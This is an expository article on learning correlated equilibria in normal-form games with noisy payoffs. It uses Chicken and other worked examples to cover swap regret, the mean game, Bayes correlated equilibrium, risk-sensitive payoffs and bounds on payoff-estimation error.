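# Learning Correlated Equilibria in Normal-Form Games with Noisy Payoffs

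## Games, correlated equilibrium and learning from payoffs

In game theory, a correlated equilibrium is a probability distribution over the joint actions of several players from which no player gains by deviating alone. Robert Aumann introduced the idea in 1974 as a generalisation of Nash equilibrium. One can picture a mediator who draws a combination of actions, one for each player, from a distribution that everybody knows, and privately tells each player their own action. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if every player does best to follow the advice when the others follow theirs. Traffic lights work this way, since a driver who sees green infers that the cross street has red, and goes.

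Players can also reach a correlated equilibrium without a mediator. If they play the same game repeatedly and each adjusts its play in response to its past payoffs, the record of their joint choices can come to satisfy the equilibrium condition. The classical theorems assume that the same joint choices always give the same payoffs, but payoffs are often random. A commuter who picks a route learns only that morning's travel time, which depends on the weather as well as the other drivers. A seller who sets a price learns only that day's takings. Hartline (2026) observes in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* that sellers on Airbnb, eBay and similar marketplaces already leave such repeated decisions to algorithms. The problem is to learn a correlated equilibrium from random payoffs, when the players' choices affect only the average payoff, and to work out how many rounds that takes.

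### Normal-form games

In a normal-form game, all players choose one action at the same time, and each receives a payoff that depends on all the choices. Suppose there are M players with N actions each. An action profile $a = (a_1, \dots, a_M)$ contains one action for every player, and $u_i(a)$, a number between 0 and 1, is player i's payoff under that profile. We write $a_{-i}$ for the actions of everyone except player i. There are $N^M$ profiles, so the full payoff table gets large quickly. Ten players with ten actions each have ten billion profiles.

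The two-player game Chicken is small enough to work by hand. Two drivers head towards each other, and each can Dare (keep going) or Swerve. Each cell lists the row player's payoff first.

| | Column player Dares | Column player Swerves |
|---|---|---|
| Row player Dares | 0, 0 | 0.7, 0.2 |
| Row player Swerves | 0.2, 0.7 | 0.6, 0.6 |

These are the payoffs with which Aumann (1987), in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, illustrated the concept, divided by ten.

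A Nash equilibrium is a choice of strategy for every player, possibly a random one, such that no player gains by changing its own strategy while the others keep theirs. The players randomise independently. Chicken has three Nash equilibria: one driver Dares and the other Swerves, the same with the roles reversed, and a mixed one in which each driver Swerves with probability 2/3. In the mixed equilibrium both actions earn 0.467 on average, so neither driver has a reason to prefer one. Aumann doubted that players would play such an equilibrium, since each has reason to play its part only if it expects the others to play theirs. Hartline recounts a computational objection, that under standard assumptions no algorithm finds a Nash equilibrium in every two-player game in a reasonable amount of time. Players who follow a definite procedure therefore cannot do so either.

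### Correlated equilibrium and its relatives

Correlated equilibrium (CE) drops the requirement of independence. Let D be a distribution over action profiles. A swap function φ for player i is a rule that assigns to each of its N actions the action to be played in its place, such as "whenever the advice is Dare, Swerve; otherwise obey". D is a correlated equilibrium if, for every player i and every swap function φ,

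$$\mathbb{E}_{a \sim D}\big[u_i(\phi(a_i), a_{-i})\big] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{a \sim D}\big[u_i(a_i, a_{-i})\big].$$

The right side is the player's average payoff from obeying the recommendations, and the left side is the average payoff from applying φ to each recommendation while the other players obey. Each player has $N^N$ swap functions, but a swap function treats each recommendation separately, so it is enough to check that, for every pair of actions b and c, a player told to play b does not gain on average by playing c instead.

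The distribution on Chicken that puts probability 1/3 on each profile except (Dare, Dare) is a CE. A driver told to Swerve knows that the other was told Dare or Swerve with equal probability. The expected payoff is then ½ × 0.2 + ½ × 0.6 = 0.40 from Swerve and ½ × 0 + ½ × 0.7 = 0.35 from Dare. A driver told to Dare knows that the other was told to Swerve, so the payoff is 0.7 from Dare and 0.6 from Swerve. Obeying is therefore better in both cases. Each driver's expected payoff under this distribution is 0.5, and no Nash equilibrium of the game, or lottery over its Nash equilibria, gives both drivers that much. However, a driver who always plays Dare gets 0.467, only 1/30 less than one who obeys.

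D is an ε-correlated equilibrium (ε-CE) if the inequality holds with ε added to the right-hand side, so that no swap function gains more than ε on average. In Chicken, for example, if both drivers toss fair coins, each earns 0.375 on average. A driver who replaced every Dare with Swerve would earn 0.40, and no swap function does better, so coin-tossing is a 0.025-CE.

Definitions of approximate correlated equilibrium differ in a way that matters when the number of actions N is large. *A Simple Adaptive Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium* (Hart and Mas-Colell, 2000) bounds the player's gain from replacing a single recommended action. Peng and Rubinstein (2023), in *Fast swap regret minimization and applications to approximate correlated equilibria*, point out that if every player picks uniformly among its N actions, any one action comes up only 1/N of the time, so replacing it gains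 at most 1/N whatever the payoffs are. Under this definition, uniform play is therefore an approximate equilibrium of every game with many actions. The definition based on swap functions avoids this problem because it bounds the total gain from replacing any or all of the N actions at once. The two definitions agree at ε = 0.

A coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE) is a weaker condition in which a player may only switch to one fixed action, decided before hearing the recommendation. In the formula, the swap functions shrink to the N constant ones. Every CE is therefore a CCE. In Chicken the converse holds too, since "always Dare" differs from obedience only when the advice is Swerve, and Forges and Ray (2024), in *"Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies": Back to the roots*, note that the two sets coincide whenever every player has two actions. With three actions they come apart.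 Forges and Ray retell an example by Hervé Moulin and Jean-Philippe Vial with these payoffs (on a scale from 0 to 7):

| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 3, 3 | 1, 1 | 4, 1 |
| Middle | 1, 4 | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |
| Bottom | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 2, 7 |

Suppose the mediator chooses (Top, Left), (Middle, Centre) or (Bottom, Right) with probability 1/3 each. Each player gets 4 on average by obeying and at most 8/3 by always playing one action, so this is a CCE. But a row player who hears Bottom knows that the other player heard Right, and would get 4 by playing Top but only 2 by obeying. Playing Top whenever told Bottom therefore raises the row player's average payoff by 2/3. The only CE is (Top, Left), which gives each player 3. So a CCE can include advice that a player would disobey on hearing it.

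Unlike Nash equilibria, correlated equilibria are easy to compute from a payoff table of moderate size. The conditions are linear in the probabilities that D assigns to the profiles, so a linear program finds a solution. This requires knowing every player's payoffs, but a player in a repeated game usually knows much less.

### Wins and losses

The payoffs in Chicken can also be random. In each round, a driver receives either 1 (a win) or 0 (a loss), and the table gives the probabilities of winning. If both Swerve, each wins with probability 0.6. If one Dares and the other Swerves, the driver who Dares wins with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.2. If both Dare, both lose. The original table is now the mean game, the normal-form game with fixed payoffs equal to the averages of the random ones. *Learning in Multi-Player Stochastic Games* (2022) calls a normal-form game with random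 payoffs of this kind a "game with stochastic rewards".

A driver who sees only its own result learns little from one round. A loss after Swerving may mean that the other driver Dared, or that both Swerved and the driver lost by chance. In the equilibrium above, a driver who hears Swerve should prefer Swerving because it wins 40 per cent of the time, while Daring wins 35 per cent. After n tries of an action, its estimated win rate has a typical error of about 0.49/√n, so the driver needs nearly a hundred tries of that action to bring the error down to the 0.05 gap.

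### Regret

Learning theory measures a player's record by its regret, the amount by which some alternative way of playing would have earned more over the same rounds. Start without noise. Over T rounds a player chooses actions $a^1, \dots, a^T$, and $r^t(b)$ is what action b would have paid in round t against the actions that the others actually took. External regret compares the player's earnings with those of the best single action, and swap regret compares them with those of the best swap function:

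$$\text{external regret} = \max_{b} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \big[r^t(b) - r^t(a^t)\big], \qquad \text{swap regret} = \max_{\phi} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \big[r^t(\phi(a^t)) - r^t(a^t)\big].$$

Average regret is regret divided by T. Swap regret is never smaller than external regret, because the swap functions include the constant functions.

Suppose both drivers Dare for five rounds and then both Swerve for five. With the payoffs in the table, each earns 3.0. Against the same opponent moves, always Daring would have earned 3.5 and always Swerving 4.0, so the external regret is 1.0. Swerving whenever the driver Dared and Daring whenever the driver Swerved would have earned 4.5, so the swap regret is 1.5. Both regrets hold the opponent's ten moves fixed, so they don't account for how a real opponent might have responded to the change.

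How a player can keep regret low depends on its feedback. Under full-information feedback, a player sees after each round the payoff that each of its actions would have given, while under bandit feedback it sees only the payoff of the action it played. *From External to Internal Regret* (Blum and Mansour, 2007) gives the example of a driver who chooses among several routes to work and observes the travel time only on the route taken. The term "bandit" comes from slot machines, or one-armed bandits, where a gambler learns only about the machines they play. Noisy Chicken, as described above, is a bandit problem.

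Learning is harder partly because the other players are also learning, so their behaviour changes. The standard approach is to assume nothing about them and prove guarantees against an adaptive adversary, an imagined opponent that sets each round's payoffs knowing the learner's past actions. Such a guarantee holds whatever the real opponents do. Peng and Rubinstein distinguish this adversary from an oblivious one, which fixes all payoffs before play begins, and from a stronger one that also sees the learner's action probabilities for the current round. An adaptive adversary is enough for games, since players choose simultaneously and can react only to the past.

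A learner facing an adaptive adversary has to randomise. Hartline shows that if the learner's choices are predictable, the adversary can assign a payoff of 0 to the action the learner is about to take and 1 to all the others. The learner then gets a total payoff of 0, while some fixed action would have received 1 in at least half the rounds. Without opponents, when each action's payoffs are independent draws from a fixed distribution, the deterministic rule of playing the action with the best payoffs so far is optimal. A game with noisy payoffs has features of both settings, because the noise is drawn independently each round but each action's payoff distribution depends on the other players' choices.

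Randomised rules can achieve low swap regret. With full information, *On the Complexity of Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* (2026) gives the number of rounds to reach an average swap regret of ε as roughly N/ε², up to logarithmic factors.

### From low regret to equilibrium

*Calibrated Learning and Correlated Equilibrium* (Foster and Vohra, 1997) gave the first result connecting learning with CE. In its setting, players predict each other's next move and play a best reply to the prediction. The predictions need only be calibrated, meaning that in the rounds where a player gave Dare a probability of 30 per cent, the opponent Dared about 30 per cent of the time. The frequencies of joint play then approach the set of correlated equilibria. This is because, in the rounds where a driver Swerved, Swerving was a best reply to each forecast, so it is also a best reply to their average,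 and calibration makes that average match how often the opponent played each move in those rounds.

Hart and Mas-Colell proposed a procedure that uses regrets instead of forecasts. Each player either repeats its last action or switches to another, and the probability of switching to a given action is proportional to how much the player would have gained by always playing that action in place of the last one. They proved that the frequencies of play converge to the set of correlated equilibria if and only if all these regrets go to zero. Blum and Mansour gave a version for a finite number of rounds, showing that if every player's average swap regret after T rounds is at most ε, the history of play is an ε-CE.

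The proof is short. Treat the history as a mediator. Let D be the distribution that picks one of the T past rounds uniformly at random and recommends the action profile $a^t$ of that round. For any player i and any swap function φ,

$$\mathbb{E}_{a \sim D}\big[u_i(\phi(a_i), a_{-i}) - u_i(a)\big] = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[u_i(\phi(a_i^t), a_{-i}^t) - u_i(a^t)\big].$$

The left side is the player's gain from deviating from the mediator's recommendations according to φ. The right side is the player's average regret for not having used φ, which is at most the player's average swap regret and therefore at most ε. This holds for every player and every φ, so D is an ε-CE.

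The two sides are equal. In the ten rounds of Chicken above, both drivers have an average swap regret of 0.15, so the distribution that puts probability ½ on (Dare, Dare) and ½ on (Swerve, Swerve) is a 0.15-CE and not an ε-CE for any smaller ε. Regret can hold the opponents' moves fixed because a mediator's advice to the others does not change when one player disobeys. The same argument with external regret gives a CCE. Many analyses compute regret from the probabilities with which a player chose, rather than from the action drawn. *Learning (Coarse)-Correlated Equilibria in General-Sum Games* (Barakat, 2025) extends the argument to that case, with the average of the players' joint mixed strategies as the equilibrium.

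The conclusion is about the record of play as a whole. Play itself need not settle down, and the record may drift from one equilibrium to another while staying close to the set of correlated equilibria.

The equality can fail when payoffs are noisy, because its proof uses the same function $u_i$ in both the equilibrium condition and the regret. With random payoffs, the equilibrium condition concerns the averages in the mean game, while regret is usually measured on the payoffs drawn. Suppose a driver Swerves ten times against an opponent who also Swerves, wins four times, and would have won nine times by Daring. The driver's regret on the payoffs drawn (realised-payoff regret) is 9 − 4 = 5, but its regret on the averages (mean-payoff regret) is 10 × (0.7 − 0.6) = 1. Under bandit feedback, the driver never sees the payoffs it would have received by Daring, and both drivers base their next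 moves on the random payoffs they did receive. The classical proof does not establish whether players who keep their regret low on the draws also keep it low on the averages, or how many rounds they need for this to hold with a failure probability of at most δ.

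## What a correlated equilibrium means when payoffs are random

When payoffs are random, William Brown's definitions in *Learning in Multi-Player Stochastic Games* require that no player gains on average by deviating from the mediator's recommendation. Requiring obedience to be best whatever payoffs come up would be too strict. Suppose every result in win-or-lose Chicken is an independent draw. Whatever distribution the mediator uses, in some rounds a driver will lose by obeying when doing the opposite would have won, so no distribution would qualify.

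### The model and the equilibrium condition

A game with stochastic rewards has a probability distribution r over payoff tables in place of a single fixed table. A table θ lists a payoff between 0 and 1 for every player under every action profile, and $u_i(a, \theta)$ is player i's payoff when the players choose profile a and the table is θ. A round goes as follows:

1. The players choose their actions at the same time.
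2. Chance selects a table θ from r, independently of the actions and of all earlier tables.
3. Each player i receives $u_i(a, \theta)$ and sees that number only, not the rest of the table or anyone else's payoff.

In win-or-lose Chicken, a table gives each driver a payoff of 1 or 0 in each of the four cells, making eight entries in all. The table fixes both the payoff each driver got and the payoff it would have got from the other action, so we can say that a driver who Swerved "would have won" by Daring.

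A distribution D over action profiles is an ε-correlated equilibrium of this game if, for every player i and every swap function φ,

$$\mathbb{E}_{a \sim D,\, \theta \sim r}\big[u_i(\phi(a_i), a_{-i}, \theta)\big] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{a \sim D,\, \theta \sim r}\big[u_i(a_i, a_{-i}, \theta)\big] + \varepsilon.$$

This condition differs from the one for fixed payoffs only in that the average is over the payoff tables as well as the recommendations. The mediator draws a from D without seeing θ, so a and θ are independent. Brown's theorem that players with low swap regret still reach equilibrium uses the same definition.

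### Why only the averages matter

Let $\bar u_i(a) = \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim r}[u_i(a, \theta)]$ be player i's average payoff under profile a, which is its payoff in the mean game. For any swap function φ,

$$\mathbb{E}_{a \sim D,\, \theta \sim r}\big[u_i(\phi(a_i), a_{-i}, \theta)\big] = \sum_{a} D(a) \sum_{\theta} r(\theta)\, u_i(\phi(a_i), a_{-i}, \theta) = \sum_{a} D(a)\, \bar u_i(\phi(a_i), a_{-i}).$$

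The first step uses the independence of a and θ to write their joint probability as D(a) × r(θ). The second step replaces the inner sum with $\bar u_i$, by definition. Taking φ to be the rule "always obey" gives the same identity for the right-hand side of the equilibrium condition. The condition is therefore the same inequality with random payoffs as in the mean game, so the two games have the same ε-correlated equilibria for every ε. Since every finite game has a correlated equilibrium, so does every game with stochastic rewards, and the linear program that computes one from a payoff table also works here when given the average payoffs.

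Each inequality involves only one player's payoffs, so how the players' random payoffs are related does not affect whether a distribution is a correlated equilibrium. For example, when both drivers Swerve, each wins with probability 0.6. The table shows three of the many ways their results could be related.

| Result when both Swerve | Independent luck | Shared luck | Opposed luck |
|---|---|---|---|
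| Both win | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Only the row player wins | 0.24 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Only the column player wins | 0.24 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Neither wins | 0.16 | 0.40 | 0 |

The drivers win and lose together under shared luck, and at least one of them always wins under opposed luck. Each driver wins with probability 0.6 in every column, so the mean game is the same, and the distribution that puts probability 1/3 on each profile except (Dare, Dare) is an equilibrium in all three cases.

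In a correlated equilibrium, no player gains on average by disobeying the advice, though disobeying would often have paid more in a particular round. Suppose a driver obeys the advice to Swerve and the other driver also Swerves. If the results of Swerving and Daring are independent, the driver loses but would have won by Daring in 0.4 × 0.7 = 28 per cent of such rounds. The driver still has no reason to disobey, because they cannot tell beforehand which rounds these are.

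Researchers who study games through simulators use the same construction. In *Learning Equilibria of Simulation-Based Games*, Areyan Viqueria, Cousins and colleagues (2019) assume a program that returns noisy payoffs for any action profile. They define an "expected normal-form game" from the average payoffs, which is the same as the mean game, and look for its equilibria.

The identity fails if players know something about θ when they choose, and it is irrelevant if they care about more than their average payoff. It also requires the same distribution r in every round, since otherwise there is no single mean game.

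### Players who know something about the draw

Suppose two roads lead into town, and every morning an accident blocks one of them, each with probability 1/2. The clear road has payoff 1 and the blocked road has payoff 0. In the mean game both roads have payoff 0.5, so every choice is optimal and gives a driver 0.5 on average. A driver who hears an accurate traffic report before leaving gets 1. The driver's action now depends on θ, so the step that multiplied D(a) by r(θ) is no longer valid, even though r and the mean game are unchanged.

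Learners with bandit feedback get no such report. A learner's action in round t can depend on all its past payoffs, but the tables are independent from round to round, so those payoffs contain no information about the table drawn in round t. They only help the learner estimate the average payoffs and predict the other players' actions.

In 1973 John Harsanyi studied games with the opposite timing, adding a small random disturbance to each player's payoffs that only that player sees before acting. In Chicken, for example, suppose each driver's payoff for Swerving is reduced by an amount drawn independently and uniformly from −0.05 to 0.05. If the drivers see their reductions only after acting, the mean game is the original Chicken, because the reductions average zero, and in its mixed equilibrium each driver Swerves with probability 2/3. If each driver sees its own reduction before acting,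 there is an equilibrium in which a driver Swerves whenever its reduction is below 0.0125, which has probability 62.5 per cent. A driver whose reduction is 0.0125 is indifferent, since against an opponent who Swerves 62.5 per cent of the time, Daring earns 0.4375 and Swerving earns 0.45 minus the reduction.

In the second version, each driver's cost determines its action, which looks random only to the other driver. As the range of costs shrinks to zero, the frequency of Swerving tends to 2/3. Harsanyi used this to explain why players might behave as a mixed equilibrium predicts even though they have no reason to randomise. The informed drivers' joint play is not quite an equilibrium of the mean game, because with the original Chicken payoffs a driver would gain about 0.005 by replacing every Dare with Swerve. This gap is small because the disturbances are small, whereas in the two-roads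 example, where the draw decides everything, information is worth half the payoff scale.

A mediator may also know the draw. *Information Design, Bayesian Persuasion, and Bayes Correlated Equilibrium* (Bergemann and Morris, 2016) describes a bank that is solvent or insolvent with equal probability. A depositor who withdraws gets 0, while one who stays gets −1 if the bank is insolvent and y, between 0 and 1, if it is solvent. If y = 0.5, staying gives an average payoff of −0.25, so the depositor always withdraws in the mean game.

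Now suppose a regulator knows whether the bank is solvent and wants the depositor to stay. The regulator recommends staying whenever the bank is solvent, and in half of the cases where it is insolvent. A depositor who is told to stay infers that the bank is solvent with probability 2/3, so the expected payoff from staying is ⅔ × 0.5 − ⅓ × 1 = 0. Withdrawing is no better, so the depositor has no reason to disobey and stays 75 per cent of the time, whereas in every correlated equilibrium of the mean game the depositor never stays.

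Bergemann and Morris call the general concept a Bayes correlated equilibrium. It is a joint distribution of states, private signals and actions under which each player's recommended action is optimal given its signal and the recommendation. If the players have no signals and the recommendations do not depend on the state, this reduces to the condition for games with stochastic rewards. Every correlated equilibrium of the mean game is a Bayes correlated equilibrium for uninformed players, but the bank example shows that the converse is false. A bandit learner's choice is independent of the current payoff table, so it cannot produce the outcomes that need an informed mediator.

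The set of Bayes correlated equilibria shrinks as the players' own signals become more informative. The same two economists prove this in *Bayes correlated equilibrium and the comparison of information structures in games* (2016), using their own definition of "more informative" for several players at once. In the bank example, suppose the depositor sees a signal that is right 80 per cent of the time, and the regulator knows what the depositor saw. The depositor must then withdraw from an insolvent bank with probability at least 0.7, up from 0.5 without the signal, and stays at most 65 per cent of the time. With a perfect signal, the depositor stays exactly when the bank is solvent, whatever the regulator recommends.

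Correlated equilibrium can also be extended in several ways to games with private information. *Bayes correlated equilibria and no-regret dynamics* (Fujii, 2023) compares four extensions to Bayesian games, in which each player learns a private "type" before choosing an action and the payoffs depend on everyone's types. The extensions differ in how much the mediator knows about the types and in which deviations a player may consider. In a communication equilibrium, for instance, the players report their types to the mediator, and nobody gains by lying, disobeying, or doing both. Ordinary swap functions do not cover lies, so Fujii defines a larger measure, untruthful swap regret, and proves that players who keep it low reach a communication equilibrium. If every player has only one possible type, all four extensions reduce to the ordinary correlated equilibrium. This is the case in games with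 stochastic rewards, because players learn nothing about the payoff table until they have acted.

### Payoffs in money

The equilibrium condition also assumes that each player wants the highest average payoff. This is true by definition when payoffs are utilities, because utilities are defined so that players prefer a higher average. It is usually not true of money. Many people would take £60 for certain over a 70 per cent chance of £100, even though the gamble pays £70 on average.

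The distinction does not matter in win-or-lose Chicken. If a driver values a win at v and a loss at w, a chance p of winning is worth w + p(v − w) on average. When the driver prefers winning to losing, this value increases with p, so the driver ranks options by their chance of winning, regardless of how much the driver dislikes risk. Attitudes to risk can affect the ranking once there are three or more possible payoffs.

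Suppose the drivers play for money, and a driver's utility from winning £m is √(m/100). Each extra pound adds less utility than the one before, so the driver is risk-averse.

| Situation of the driver | Winnings | Average winnings | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dares, the other Swerves | £100 with probability 0.7, otherwise nothing | £70 | 0.70 |
| Both Swerve | £60 for certain | £60 | 0.77 |
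| Swerves, the other Dares | £20 for certain | £20 | 0.45 |
| Both Dare | nothing | £0 | 0 |

The average winnings are the payoffs of Chicken multiplied by 100. If the drivers maximize average winnings, both Swerving is not an equilibrium, since either would gain £10 on average by Daring. If they maximize average utility, Swerving is better whatever the other driver does, so the only correlated equilibrium is for both to Swerve. Taking the utility of the average winnings also gives the wrong answer, because √0.7 is 0.84, which makes Daring look better than the sure £60. One has to convert each payoff into utility before averaging.

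A learner can convert its payoffs to utilities without knowing anything about the game. After each round, it applies its own utility function to the payoff it received and passes the result to its learning rule. Different players can use different functions. The converted payoffs form another game with stochastic rewards, whose mean game is the table of average utilities.

The right utility function for a repeated player is less obvious. *Risk-Averse Equilibrium for Games* (2020) proposes an equilibrium based on probabilities instead of expected payoffs, and recommends it mostly for games played once, because the action with the highest expected payoff tends to accumulate more over many rounds. Over 100 rounds against an opponent who always Swerves, a driver who always Dares wins £7,000 on average, and has only about a 1 per cent chance of winning less than the £6,000 that Swerving guarantees.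 If the driver spends each day's winnings that day, the square root should be applied to each round's winnings. If only the final total counts, there is much less risk to avoid, and average winnings are a fair approximation of utility.

Some attitudes to risk do not fit any utility function. *Equilibria in Multiplayer Graph Games* (2026) gives the general form of a risk-sensitive equilibrium, in which a deviation counts as profitable if it improves some chosen measure of risk, in place of the expected payoff. Gangwani and Sinha (2026), in *Data-Driven Games with Coherent Risk Measures*, develop the idea for normal-form games where the players know the payoffs only from a set of sampled tables. One of their measures, the mean-semideviation, subtracts from the average payoff a multiple γ of the average shortfall below it:

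$$\rho(X) = \mathbb{E}[X] - \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\, \mathbb{E}[X] - X)\big], \qquad 0 \le \gamma \le 1.$$

Another measure, the conditional value-at-risk, is the average payoff over the worst cases, such as the worst 10 per cent. Each measure in this family also equals the lowest expected payoff over some set of probability distributions, so a player who uses one is in effect guarding against having the wrong probabilities.

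Gangwani and Sinha's example has two equally likely payoff tables. One player chooses Up or Down and the other chooses Left or Right. In the first table, (Up, Left) and (Down, Right) have payoff 1 and the other two profiles have payoff 0. In the second table, these payoffs are swapped. Every profile has a mean payoff of 0.5, so every distribution over profiles is a correlated equilibrium of the mean game. With γ = 1, any single profile has payoff 0 or 1 with equal probability, so its average shortfall is 0.25 and its value is 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25. But if the first player tosses a fair coin between Up and Down, the expected payoff is 0.5 in both tables, so the shortfall is zero and the mixture has value 0.5.

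A player can thus value a mixture more than any of the actions in it. Gangwani and Sinha conclude that these games are not matrix games, meaning that one cannot find the value of a mixture by averaging the values of its profiles. The proof that low swap regret leads to equilibrium treats the value of the whole record as the average over its rounds, so it does not carry over to such players. Gangwani and Sinha study a Nash-type equilibrium, in which players randomise independently, and show that approximating one under these measures is as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in an ordinary two-player game.

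One may also doubt that the coin removes any risk, since the player who tosses it still gets 0 or 1, each half the time. The model treats uncertainty about the payoff table as risk, but not the player's own coin toss. This is reasonable if the worry is about wrong probabilities, but less so if it is about getting 0.

### Payoffs that drift, and payoffs known only approximately

The mean game also depends on payoffs being drawn independently from the same distribution r in every round. Suppose, in the two-road example, that the accident takes days to clear, so the road blocked today is blocked tomorrow with probability 0.9. Each road is still clear on half of all days, so the table of long-run averages gives 0.5 for every entry. But past payoffs now help predict the next day's, and a driver who takes the same road again after a clear day and switches after a blocked one earns 0.9 on average.

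Payoffs can also drift because the players are learning. This happens in the games studied in *Learning in Multi-Player Stochastic Games*. A stochastic game, in this older sense, moves from one state to another depending on what the players do, and a player's reward for an action includes the value of the state it leads to. A game with stochastic rewards is a single state of such a game. Brown's algorithm for stochastic games runs a separate copy of a swap-regret learner in each state and adds an estimate of the next state's value to each reward. When the estimate for a later state changes, the payoffs in earlier states change too, and the algorithm resets all the learners in those earlier states. With S states and H steps, the algorithm can take up to (S + 1)^H + 1 long batches of play, which is 28 batches for two states and three steps, and 1,025 for three states and five steps.

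Small changes do not call for anything so drastic, because an equilibrium for slightly wrong payoffs is an approximate equilibrium for the right ones. Let $\hat u$ be a payoff table, perhaps an estimate, in which every entry is within η of the true average:

$$|\hat u_i(a) - \bar u_i(a)| \le \eta \quad \text{for every player } i \text{ and every profile } a.$$

If D is an ε-correlated equilibrium of the game with payoffs $\hat u$, then it is an (ε + 2η)-correlated equilibrium of the mean game. To see this, take any player i and any swap function φ. Then

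$$
\begin{aligned}
\mathbb{E}_{a \sim D}\big[\bar u_i(\phi(a_i), a_{-i})\big]
&\le \mathbb{E}_{a \sim D}\big[\hat u_i(\phi(a_i), a_{-i})\big] + \eta \\
&\le \mathbb{E}_{a \sim D}\big[\hat u_i(a)\big] + \varepsilon + \eta \\
&\le \mathbb{E}_{a \sim D}\big[\bar u_i(a)\big] + \varepsilon + 2\eta.
\end{aligned}
$$

The first and third lines hold because the two tables differ by at most η in every entry, and so by at most η in any average of entries. The second line is the equilibrium condition for $\hat u$. The error enters twice because the estimated payoff may be both too high for obeying and too low for deviating.

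No factor smaller than 2 works in general. Suppose the estimated payoffs for Daring against a Swerver and for Swerving against a Swerver are both 0.65, while the true values are 0.7 and 0.6. Each estimate is then off by η = 0.05. In the estimated game, both drivers Swerving is an exact equilibrium, because Daring would give the same payoff. In the true game, a driver who Dares instead gains 0.1, which is 2η.

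The argument also works with the two tables exchanged, so every exact equilibrium of the mean game is a 2η-equilibrium of the estimated game. The set of all 2η-equilibria of the estimated game therefore contains every true equilibrium, and its other members are at worst 4η-equilibria of the mean game. Areyan Viqueria and colleagues proved both statements for Nash equilibria, following *A Generalised Method for Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis* (2018), which showed that an exact Nash equilibrium of the estimated game is a 2η-equilibrium of the true one. *Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (2024), a survey of this work, calls the two properties perfect recall and approximate precision. In *Computational and Data Requirements for Learning Generic Properties of Simulation-Based Games*, Cousins, Mishra and colleagues (2022) showed more generally that regret changes by at most twice the largest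 change in any payoff, and noted that their theory also covers correlated equilibria. The proof above does not assume that players randomise independently, so the same bounds hold for correlated equilibria.

The bound can be pessimistic. A player's incentives depend only on the differences between the payoffs of its own actions, so an error that shifts all of those payoffs equally, with the others' actions held fixed, doesn't affect the equilibria, however large it is. For example, if the forecaster misjudges the weather and every route takes ten minutes longer than predicted, the equilibria are the same. But the lemma requires accuracy in every entry of a payoff table that grows exponentially with the number of players, so the number of samples is the main obstacle to using it.

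Suppose the payoffs drift, but the table $\bar u^t$ of average payoffs in each round t stays within η of a fixed table $\bar u$. If every player's average swap regret, computed with each round's averages, is at most ε, the same three lines applied round by round show that the record of play is an (ε + 2η)-correlated equilibrium of the game with payoffs $\bar u$. Whether that is good enough depends on the game. If the payoffs in Chicken drift by up to 0.05 in either direction over the year, the error can grow by 0.1. Daring against a driver who always Swerves gains only 0.1, so a record in which both drivers always Swerve would count as an equilibrium at that tolerance.

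## Proofs that low swap regret still leads to equilibrium

If every player's average mean-payoff swap regret is at most ε, the history of play is an ε-CE of the mean game, by the same identity as with fixed payoffs. But a learner's guarantee bounds realised-payoff regret, because the learner sees only the payoff draws. A proof for noisy games therefore has to show that this guarantee still holds when payoffs are random, and then derive a bound on mean-payoff regret from it.

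### Why a guarantee against an adversary covers noise

Consider round t from player i's side. The other players choose $a_{-i}^t$ and chance draws the table $\theta^t$. Together they settle what each of player i's actions would pay:

$$b^t(c) = u_i(c, a_{-i}^t, \theta^t) \quad \text{for each action } c.$$

In each round, player i faces a list of N noisy payoffs, one for each action, and sees only the entry for the action it played. An adaptive adversary that knows the learner's past actions may choose any list of N payoffs between 0 and 1, so it could have chosen this one. A swap-regret bound that holds against every adversary therefore applies, with the same constants, to the player's realised-payoff regret in the noisy game. The list is random, but a bound that holds for every plan the adversary might follow also holds when the plan is chosen at random.

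This argument assumes very little about the noise. Payoffs must stay between 0 and 1, and neither the random draws nor the other players' moves may depend on the player's current action.

One can also think of chance as an extra player whose "action" is the payoff table. The payoffs are then a fixed function of all players' actions, so the old identity applies. If every player's average realised-payoff regret is at most ε, the record of pairs $(a^t, \theta^t)$ satisfies the equilibrium inequality for the M real players. However, actions and tables can be related in the record by coincidence. For example, the driver who Swerved ten times, won four and would have won nine by Daring has a record in which the tables seem to favour Daring far more than they do on average. The noise is independent of the actions in each round, so such coincidences should fade over time, and the proofs differ in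 how they use this.

### The average over many runs

One might want to prove two claims. Claim A is about the distribution of play averaged over rounds and over reruns of the learners, and Claim B is about the one history that occurred.

For a swap function φ, let $g^t(\varphi)$ be the amount player i would have gained in round t on the draw, and $\bar g^t(\varphi)$ the gain on the averages:

$$g^t(\varphi) = u_i(\varphi(a_i^t), a_{-i}^t, \theta^t) - u_i(a^t, \theta^t), \qquad \bar g^t(\varphi) = \bar u_i(\varphi(a_i^t), a_{-i}^t) - \bar u_i(a^t).$$

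Realised-payoff regret is the largest total of the first over all φ, and mean-payoff regret is the largest total of the second.

Now let $\bar D$ be the distribution that gives each profile a the probability

$$\bar D(a) = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \Pr(a^t = a),$$

where the probability covers the noise and the learners' own randomisation. Fix φ before play starts. Given everything that happened before round t, the table $\theta^t$ is independent of the profile $a^t$, so averaging over the table turns $u_i$ into $\bar u_i$ and $\mathbb{E}[g^t(\varphi)] = \mathbb{E}[\bar g^t(\varphi)]$. Adding up the rounds gives

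$$\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \bar D}\big[\bar u_i(\varphi(a_i), a_{-i}) - \bar u_i(a)\big] = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}[\bar g^t(\varphi)] = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}[g^t(\varphi)].$$

The right-hand side is the expected average gain from φ on the draws. If the learner guarantees that this is at most ε for every φ, then $\bar D$ is an ε-CE of the mean game. The argument uses no concentration inequality and needs no extra rounds, so noise affects the result only through the learner's guarantee.

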